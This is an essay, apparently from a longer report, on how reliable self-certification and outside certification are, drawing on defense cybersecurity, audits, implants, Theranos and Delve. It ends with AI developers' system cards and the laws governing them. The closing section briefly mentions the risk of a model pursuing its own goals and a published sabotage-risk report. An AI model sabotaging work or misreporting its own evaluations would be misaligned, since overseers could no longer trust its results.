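Many defense contractors hold information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings. Their contracts oblige them to protect it by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements that includes multifactor authentication (asking users for more than a password). At first, a company attested that it met the requirements just by accepting the contract.

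The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found deficiencies at all nine contractors it examined from its sample. The sample was not random, and nine companies are too few to give a reliable rate. The auditors also found that the offices awarding the contracts had no process for verifying a company's security before or after the award. In 2022 the same office found similar gaps at research contractors, whose compliance contracting officers had also not verified.

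Since late 2020, Pentagon contractors have had to score their own security and enter the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so one that had done nothing would score -203. The Pentagon was relying mostly on these self-assessments. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives them "low" confidence because the company produced the score itself. Confidence is "medium" if government staff review the company's documents and discuss them with it, and "high" only if they also verify that the security measures are in place.

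According to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, the head of the Pentagon's assessment center said that three quarters of the 220 contractors it had assessed over about three years, up to 2022, fell short of full compliance and had to agree to fix the problems. That figure doesn't measure how many made false statements. Missing one requirement was enough to fall short, so a contractor that had reported a score of 95 could have been telling the truth. README doesn't report how the center chose the contractors.

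The figure is more useful as a starting point for judging a perfect score. If only a quarter of contractors meet all 110 requirements, a reader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27 to become 90 percent confident that a particular company does, and a self-assessment is very unlikely to be that strong.

LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, reported a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it -170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). It had lost 280 of a possible 313 points, which is hard to attribute to a few borderline judgments. The government alleged that LOGZONE had been failing to meet the requirements since May 2021, so a decline in security after the company reported its score may not explain the gap. The company agreed to pay $507,144, but the claims remain allegations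 only, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*.

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a signer may be liable for never checking as well as for lying. The Act also gives whistleblowers a share of the money, but the LOGZONE case came directly from the government's assessment, without a whistleblower, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*.

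MORSECORP had reported a score of 104 before an outside consultant told it that the true figure was -142. The company waited nearly a year to correct the record, and did so only after a federal subpoena, according to HaystackID's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*. An outsider had found the problem, but the company still controlled what the government heard about it. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million over the inaccurate score, according to Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026). Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the largest of these settlements, a more recent one with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, that allegedly lacked required security plans and submitted inaccurate assessments.

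Penalties of this size may still deter few companies, because the chance of a check is so small. About 80,000 contractors held the sensitive information, and there were 220 assessments in three years, so each contractor had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of being assessed in a given year. The Small Business Administration, cited by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $388,600 even if it assesses itself. If a firm could save all of that by doing nothing, and risked only a penalty like LOGZONE's, complying would be less expensive only if the firm expected at least a 77 percent chance of being caught. Lost contracts and legal fees add to the penalty, and whistleblowers add to the risk of being caught, but they would have to add a great deal to make compliance the less expensive choice.

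### Outside certification and its suspension

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version had five levels, which officials cut to three after heavy criticism. The Department of Defense set out the final rule in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Companies at Level 1, which hold only routine contract information, assess themselves. At Level 2, which uses the 110 requirements, some companies may assess themselves and others must hire an accredited certifier. Government staff assess the few companies at Level 3.

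A Level 2 certifier reads documents, interviews staff and tests systems, so it sees much more than the certifier in the biology example. A company that scores at least 88 and has only minor gaps may get a conditional certificate, with 180 days to close them. A full certificate lasts three years. The certifier does not return every year, so a senior company official must confirm annually that the company still complies. External certification under CMMC therefore still includes self-certification.

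The contractor chooses and pays the certifier, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system. Some rules guard against leniency. Certifiers may not assess companies they have recently helped to prepare, and they must upload their results to a government system, where officials could compare certifiers' pass rates.

Contractors complained mostly about cost. GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* gives the Pentagon's estimate of $105,000 to $118,000 for a Level 2 outside assessment. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, a firm with five employees received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. The Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm needing outside certification would spend about $593,800, or $205,000 more than one that may assess itself. By the agency's figures, a firm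 that assessed itself would still bear most of the expense, provided it did the work it claimed to have done.

The self-assessment phase began on November 10, 2025, and outside certification was to become a general condition of new Level 2 contracts a year later. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) suspended that second phase in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Its stated reason was that "prohibitive compliance costs" drove innovative companies out of defense work. SecurityWeek reports that officials also cited a shortage of approved certifiers. Self-assessments and some government assessments remain compulsory.

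A memo of September 3 told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). It concluded that marking sensitive information more clearly would do most to reduce the number of companies facing the costs. The suspension was still in place as of mid-November. Outside certification may continue anyway, since large contractors can require it of their suppliers. In a survey by Redspin, which sells these assessments, only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said that the companies above them had paused their requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

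There is little evidence on how reliable the certificates were. In another industry survey, reported by MeriTalk, 63 percent of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had paid for help preparing. Certifiers evidently do not pass every company. But nobody seems to have published what government assessors find when they re-inspect certified companies, so we can't tell how many of those companies should have failed.

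The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the certifiers, argued against a return to self-assessment, which it called "a failed methodology". It has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its account of its own experience is more persuasive because it is embarrassing. The Cyber AB admitted that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment it then paid for and the government assessment that followed. It explained that security staff who report a gap to their bosses may be reporting their own poor performance. This can distort a score even when nobody intends to deceive the government.

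The Cyber AB also complained that it had run exercises only to satisfy assessors and adopted wording that did little for security. This is roughly what Michael Power would have predicted.

### The software security form

While the Pentagon was moving towards outside certifiers, civilian agencies tried self-certification. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached government networks through a supplier's software update, the White House budget office required agencies to get signed statements from the producers of much of the software they used. Producers signed a common form stating that they followed certain secure practices, such as separating the environments where they built software, tracking where components came from, and checking for vulnerabilities. The chief executive or an employee authorized to bind the company had to sign, and a willfully false statement could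 be a crime. A producer could submit an approved outside assessor's report instead.

The form asked about practices that agencies could not see in the finished software, such as the use of multifactor authentication during development. Agencies therefore had to rely on the signer's knowledge and honesty.

The Office of Management and Budget withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). The office called the earlier policy "unproven and burdensome" and said it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. It also said the policy kept agencies from tailoring their own requirements and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies no longer have to use the form, but they still may, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security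 Memoranda* (2026).

These reasons do not include producers signing false statements. The policy may well have been "unproven", since no inspection program comparable to the Pentagon's tested whether the statements were true. Within six months the government had dropped a self-certification in one field and suspended an external certification in another, largely because both were burdensome. Neither decision is much evidence about which kind of certification is more accurate.

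### Chief executives who sign the accounts

Self-certifiers might take more care if they could go to prison for a false signature. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to certify its financial reports. They state that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly, and they take responsibility for its internal controls. An officer who willfully signs a false certification under the Act's criminal provision faces up to 20 years in prison.

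The first large group of signatures came from a separate order by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It required the heads of more than 900 companies, each with revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear to their recent accounts, in most cases by August 14, 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant stock market reaction to either the companies that certified or those that didn't.

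This fits what probability theory predicts for a compulsory signature that nearly everyone gives. The few refusals should have been informative, but some of the companies that could not sign, such as WorldCom, were already publicly disgraced. Investors may also have doubted that executives would confess when asked. By contrast, Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found small gains in share prices when banks certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, so a signature may be worth something where investors have little other information.

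Market prices show whether investors learned anything from a signature, but not whether the threat of punishment improved the accounts. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies inflated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. An executive can honestly certify accounts that record such a cut. The decline in inflation through estimates is hard to attribute to the signatures, because the Act also created the PCAOB and strengthened audits, and the scandals had frightened companies.

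The words "based on my knowledge" also limit the threat. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their parts in a large accounting fraud and testified against him, but Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. If ignorance is a defense, a cautious executive could respond to the law either by checking more carefully or by asking fewer questions. Many companies required junior managers to sign similar statements to their bosses, which at least creates a record of who vouched for what.

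The Act also made auditors test the internal controls of larger companies, so managers and outsiders examined the same controls. Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that auditors detected about three quarters of the faults that companies had not yet fixed, usually by testing the controls. Managers faced personal liability and had full authority to inspect the controls, yet they missed most of these faults or left them for the auditors to find. Some may have searched less thoroughly because they knew that auditors would also test the controls.

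### Outside certifiers who made things worse or looked away

External certification did much worse on the early internet. TRUSTe sold websites a seal showing that they met its privacy standards, and many shoppers took the seal as a sign that a site was safe. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared sites that had the seal with others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spyware, junk email and similar abuses. He classed 5.4 percent of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

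Seeing the seal should thus have lowered a reader's confidence in a site from 97.5 to 94.6 percent. The seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a reader who took it as a good sign would be worse off than one who had no evidence. Edelman's explanation is that a dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust. If the certifier verifies little, the dubious sites apply and get certified.

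TRUSTe could fairly reply that it certified privacy policies and never promised an absence of spyware. A site can honestly disclose in its policy that it will show visitors a great deal of advertising. Even so, the seal misled people in the same way as a true claim to have followed a weak protocol. The difference in trustworthiness between TRUSTe-certified sites and others is not an inevitable effect of selling seals, because Edelman found that sites with a more demanding rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average.

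Vehicle inspections show that competition can make certifiers lenient even when they have full access to what they certify. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. The owner pays the fee, which the state caps, so garages cannot compete freely on price. They can instead compete by passing cars that should fail, for instance by secretly testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

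*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study was observational, and garages with many competitors may serve different drivers and cars. But the loss of customers after failed tests is direct evidence of pressure on inspectors to be lenient. Economic models also predict this loss when certifiers can lie and clients can shop around.

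### What matters more than who signs

In the defense figures, government assessors found problems that companies had missed or concealed. The assessors were outsiders, but they also had full access, took no fee from the company and had no need to please it. Because all of these factors changed at once, the comparison can't show that being outsiders made the difference.

Comparisons among outsiders separate the features better. The Gujarat experiment found that the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their readings. New York's garages were all outsiders too, and their leniency varied with how easily customers could leave. Two of the same researchers, Pierce and Snyder, had earlier found in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008) that inspectors who worked at several garages adjusted their pass rates to each garage's norms.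 Who chooses and pays the signer therefore seems to matter a great deal.

Without access, even an honest signer can do little, as TRUSTe's light checks suggest. But access does not guarantee honesty. The garages had all the access they needed and some still passed dirty cars, and MORSECORP knew its real score for months without reporting it. I would therefore treat access as necessary for a strong attestation, and look to payment and later checks for reasons to believe that the signer used it honestly.

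The evidence for liability is weaker. False Claims Act penalties did not prevent some very inaccurate scores, and the studies of Sarbanes-Oxley cannot isolate the effect of the signature. Liability depends on somebody finding the false statement, so these results don't show that it is useless. Raising the yearly chance of a government assessment from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 20 would probably improve the accuracy of contractors' scores more than doubling the fines would, and it would cost much less than certifying every company.

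An outside certifier still has the advantage that the company's managers do not control their career, which is hard to arrange for an insider. That advantage shrinks if the managers can replace the certifier next year. In the biology example, the developer chose the certifier, paid it and gave it only three documents. An internal auditor might well deserve more trust than that certifier if the auditor could open every log and reported to the board, and if a regulator sometimes repeated the auditor's work without warning.

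## Cases in which certificates were false

Field comparisons can show which arrangements tend to produce unreliable signatures, but seldom how a particular signature came to be false. Investigators who expose a fraud can often reconstruct that in detail, including what the signer knew. US authorities said the signer at one American audit firm knew almost everything about the fraud.

### BF Borgers

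BF Borgers was a Colorado accounting firm that audited hundreds of companies. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. More than 500 of those filings contained an audit report in which the firm falsely stated that it had followed the PCAOB's standards.

The firm still had files to show an inspector. The SEC found that Borgers had staff copy the working papers from a client's previous engagement and change the dates. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and falsely recorded that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work. An audit firm may not issue a report without that second review.

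The SEC counted 369 clients whose filings relied on BF Borgers's work, and found that the work behind at least 75 percent of the filings did not meet auditing standards. A reader who picked one of these filings at random should therefore have been at most 25 percent confident that the firm had done the work properly. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and to stop practicing before the SEC permanently. The fines come to less than $28,000 for each false audit report, probably less than a proper audit of a listed company costs, so the ban may have been the heavier penalty.

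When it announced the charges, the SEC credited its own staff but did not explain what had first made them suspicious. Borgers's workload was a public warning sign. Borgers was the firm's only audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024), and 500 audit reports in 30 months is one every 1.25 working days, not counting about a thousand other filings. US audit firms must name the partner in charge of each listed company's audit in a public database, so anyone could have added up the total. It was a good reason to inspect the audit files, though it would not have proved fraud.

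An inspector who opened only one file might have missed the copying, because the copied papers described a plausible audit. The inspector would have had to compare two years' papers for the same client, or ask two junior auditors separately what they had discussed at the planning meeting.

### Poly Implant Prothèse and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system without knowing about the fraud.

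European law at the time required the manufacturer to sign a declaration that its product met the legal requirements. For a high-risk product, an outside certifier also had to approve the quality system and the design file. PIP chose and paid TÜV as its certifier, and TÜV's approval allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU. TÜV did not certify individual implants. The design file accurately described an implant with approved gel, but the implants PIP made often did not contain that gel. The March test in the biology example has the same fault, since it describes a model that nobody uses.

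TÜV had to inspect the quality system periodically. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined the business records or tested an implant. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling his staff to hide the evidence from TÜV. The fraud came to light because French surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and health inspectors who went to the factory in March 2010 found the industrial silicone.

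Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had PIP implants fitted in 2008 and later removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a certifier.

The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take steps to make sure that the manufacturer met its obligations (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). This gives certifiers an incentive to examine fewer records, because they are then less likely to find evidence that would oblige them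 to act.

According to Palmer and Campbell (2017), the European Court of Justice confirmed in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the certifier's role is to protect the people who use the devices, and left national courts to decide whether a certifier is directly liable to them. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) overstated the ruling by reporting that it had cleared TÜV of responsibility. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months after the ruling.

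French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which held in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Further appeals followed. Meanwhile, a criminal court had sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud and treated TÜV as one of his victims. That judgment is compatible with the finding of negligence, since a certifier can be deceived and still be careless in failing to notice the deception.

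Checking the invoices that Schmitt mentioned was probably the cheapest way to catch PIP. An auditor could have compared the amount of approved gel the company bought with the number of implants it sold. PIP might have responded by forging invoices, but TÜV could have asked the gel's supplier for its own sales figures. A chemical test on an implant taken from a hospital's stock would have been even harder to defeat. A 2017 EU regulation now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit to the makers of such devices at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Five years is a long gap, but a manufacturer that doesn't know the date of the visit has to be ready to hide evidence at all times.

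### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops from a patient's finger. It used its own device, the Edison, for some tests and machines bought from other companies for the rest. In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported a former employee's allegation that Theranos had run some of the samples it received for proficiency testing on both kinds of machine, got different results, and submitted only those from the bought machines. If Theranos used the Edison for the same tests on patients' blood, the proficiency-testing grades measured the performance of a different machine from the one that produced those patients' results.

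A director who signs the required statement about how the laboratory handled these samples may have seen very little of that handling. Sunil Dhawan, a dermatologist who became Theranos's laboratory director in late 2014, later testified that he had visited the laboratory only twice by the following summer. CMS, the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, still held him responsible for every deficiency its inspectors found there in 2015.

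Those inspectors were carrying out a routine recertification and following up a complaint. Dark Daily (2016) lists the five most serious kinds of violation they reported, which concerned blood-cell testing, the laboratory's analytic systems (including its methods and quality control), the director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff. None of the five was a breach of the proficiency-testing rule, although CMS also found that the laboratory had broken various lesser requirements.

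In a statement published in KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*, Theranos pointed out that CMS had issued no findings on the allegation of proficiency-testing "cheating". The list of serious violations is consistent with that. But the lack of a finding does not show that the allegation was false, because inspectors may not have looked for cheating or may not have found proof.

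CMS did establish that much of the laboratory's ordinary work was unreliable, and it judged that the problems put patients in immediate jeopardy. FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* reports that Theranos withdrew two years of Edison results, sending doctors and patients corrected results for some tests and voiding others. In July 2016 CMS sanctioned the company and banned its chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, for two years. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients. Neither verdict settled whether anyone had signed a false statement about proficiency samples.

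In the same statement, Theranos listed its promise to publish its proficiency-testing pass rate as a sign of its openness. If the former employee was right, a high pass rate would have provided almost no evidence about the Edison, even if Theranos reported it accurately.

Inspectors could have tested the allegation by comparing the machine logs for proficiency samples with those for patient samples given the same test. Outsiders could have checked the results without access to the laboratory, because Theranos sold tests directly to the public in pharmacies. Kidd and colleagues (2016) did something close to this, sending 60 healthy adults to Theranos and to two large conventional laboratories. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two. This is evidence about the quality of its ordinary testing, which patients should have been able to judge from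 its proficiency grades.

### Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. It quickly reached a valuation of $300 million and has been accused of fraud, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), but nobody has established that the certificates were false.

In December 2025 several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. An anonymous article, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), followed in March. Its author claims to work for one of those clients. According to the article, Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' test results and conclusions itself. Audit firms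 then allegedly signed what Delve had written without checking it.

The article's main evidence is the leaked files, in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software. Some drafts already included the auditor's verdict before the client had described its business or signed anything. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in staff responsibilities and no departing customers during the audit period.

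Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company said that it issues no reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports. It said it expects reports to share wording because clients adopt standard sets of controls. It described the board minutes and similar documents as templates for clients to correct, not as evidence.

In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation that touched audits, and offering every active client a free second audit. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses and stolen the data for a smear campaign.

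The attacker's motives might explain a misleading selection of files, but they don't make the files fake, and Kaushik confirmed that the spreadsheet was Delve's own. Delve's point about standard wording is a good answer to the first figure, since honest companies that use the same list of controls would also share sentences, but it doesn't explain the 259 identical results well. If each client had a 90 percent chance of getting through the period without a significant change in staff responsibilities, the chance that all 259 would do so would be less than one in 500 billion. Even if each had a 99 percent chance, the chance for all 259 would be only 7 percent.

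A better defense would be that the leaked files were drafts and that auditors replaced the standard results before signing. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' test records would show whether they did.

The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve by April. This was an investor's decision, not a finding of fact, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The free second audits could provide useful evidence if Delve published how many clients failed, although the company was still offering to introduce clients to the auditors.

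If the allegations are true, a buyer could have suspected from the price that something was wrong. The anonymous author's company paid $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, and Delve included a second certificate and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the report and the certificate had cost nothing to produce, that would leave only $30 an hour for the specialists. In Gujarat, too, many plants paid less for an audit than a proper one would have cost.

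Customers who relied on the reports had a simpler check, which was to ask for the penetration test itself. Some asked the author's company, which had nothing to send because nobody had done the test. The author admits that the company had already given customers false answers about its security and kept quiet. These customers would have found it much harder to spot identical results across reports, since companies usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence and a customer may see only one from Delve. An audit firm's peer reviewers would have had a better chance of noticing because they can open several clients' files.

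### Which false certificates come to light

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says there is no way to tell how widespread such practices are, but suggests they are not the norm. That may well be right, but case reports can't confirm it because they cover only certificates that turned out to be false. The PCAOB's deficiency rates are a better guide to frequency, at least for audits, because they are calculated from a known number of inspected audits.

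Case reports also overrepresent the kinds of false certificates that are easier to discover. PIP's implants ruptured, employees complained about Theranos, and somebody leaked Delve's spreadsheet. A false statement about how often a team ran a test may never cause harm that anyone can trace to it, and if the signer believes the statement, employees have no secret to reveal.

Suppose that 20 certifiers commit large frauds and half are caught, while 1,000 are careless and one in 500 is caught. The public will hear about ten frauds and two cases of carelessness, although carelessness is 50 times as common. A reader who knew about false certificates only from scandals would overestimate how often the cause is fraud rather than carelessness, such as signing a statement on a colleague's word.

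People usually identify warning signs after they know there was a fraud. Low prices, shared templates and overworked partners are also common at honest firms. To judge how much a sign should count against a certificate, a reader would need to know how often it appears when the certificate is true, which can't be learned from an account of a single fraud.

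## AI developers' statements about their own evaluations

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Most large developers also have a safety framework, which states what test results would require them to add safeguards or hold a model back. In the biology example, the 50 percent threshold would come from the framework, and the head of safety's two claims would appear in the system card. Until 2026, a developer that broke its own framework faced little risk beyond embarrassment.

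### California and New York

California's SB 53 made these promises binding on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also report the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the reporting requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

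The law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their own frameworks. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception while the bill was under discussion and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

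The exception would probably protect the head of safety if she reported five complete runs on the engineer's word, although a court might ask whether it was reasonable not to open the logs. But it covers only statements, and the penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, also applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no exception for good faith. If the framework required five complete runs, the crashed run could therefore be a violation even if her statement was not.

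SB 53 requires no inspection or outside audit of any of this, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, whom the law protects, and on outsiders who compare published documents. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. By the deterrence condition, a $1 million penalty would deter a developer that could save $200,000 by making up three runs only if the developer expected at least a 20 percent chance of being penalized. With the original $10 million penalty, a 2 percent chance would have been enough. If an honest test would delay a launch at a cost of more than $1 million, a single penalty could not deter cheating even if detection were certain. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has more than $1 million in revenue per day.

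In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register, may not evaluate their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for ten years. But developers do not have to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may still evaluate their own systems, although the sponsor of AB 1405 said that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Another new law is stricter for companion chatbots, whose operators will need independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

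New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, and it too bans false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act differs from SB 53 mainly in who enforces it. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can write its own rules. Large developers will share the office's costs and must file a disclosure statement with the department, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement covers the company's identity and ownership, not its tests. Still, a permanent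 office with its own budget seems more likely to ask for evaluation logs than an attorney general who must first open a case.

Both laws could be struck down for an unrelated reason. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging another California law, on training data disclosure, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, some legal experts fear that an appeal court's ruling could undo AI transparency laws in general.

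### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models. Under that chapter, a developer must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

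In the biology test, the five runs should have produced 400 answers, but 50 of the answers on file were old ones that a script had pasted in. A random sample of five answers would include at least one of the 50 about half the time. The AI Office would still need the time stamps to recognize an old answer.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models itself. Giving the Commission misleading information is one of the grounds on which it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a single violation in California. However, the public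 will see at most a summary of the report, so outsiders will be less able than the AI Office to catch a false statement.

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Most providers of these systems may assess their own compliance. They check the system against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years. National authorities can inspect the paperwork later. A provider may also treat a system on the high-risk list as exempt if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk and documents its reasons.

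The EU AI Act requires assessment by an outside body in two main situations. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, needs this assessment unless it has fully applied official technical standards. AI in a product such as a medical device needs it if the rules for that product already require outside assessment. Under the Act's procedure for biometric systems, an outside body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must run its own. TÜV Rheinland had no such duty when it approved the maker of the PIP breast implants.

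None of these high-risk duties apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What system cards claim

OpenAI stated in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, that it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework. This is a claim about procedure. OpenAI also made a claim about the result, that the model "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". A High rating triggers extra safeguards under the framework. Even if the testers followed the framework faithfully, the claim about the result could be wrong if they failed to bring out the model's full ability.

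According to the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but treated it as if it had, "activating the associated safeguards". This is a sensible way to deal with a doubtful test because nobody has to rely on a claim that the model is too weak to need the safeguards. Readers must instead rely on the claim that the safeguards are in place.

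Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6 show how a claim about an evaluation's result can depend on judgment. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model can fully automate entry-level AI research, the company must explain how it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. METR, an outside evaluator, has since reviewed a report of this kind. A claim that the procedure was followed adds little here, because two careful teams could follow the same policy and reach different verdicts.

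System cards normally carry the company's name but no individual's signature. The chief executive of a listed company can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts, but under SB 53 only the developer can be fined for a false statement, not the people who work there.

### Statements that outsiders have tested

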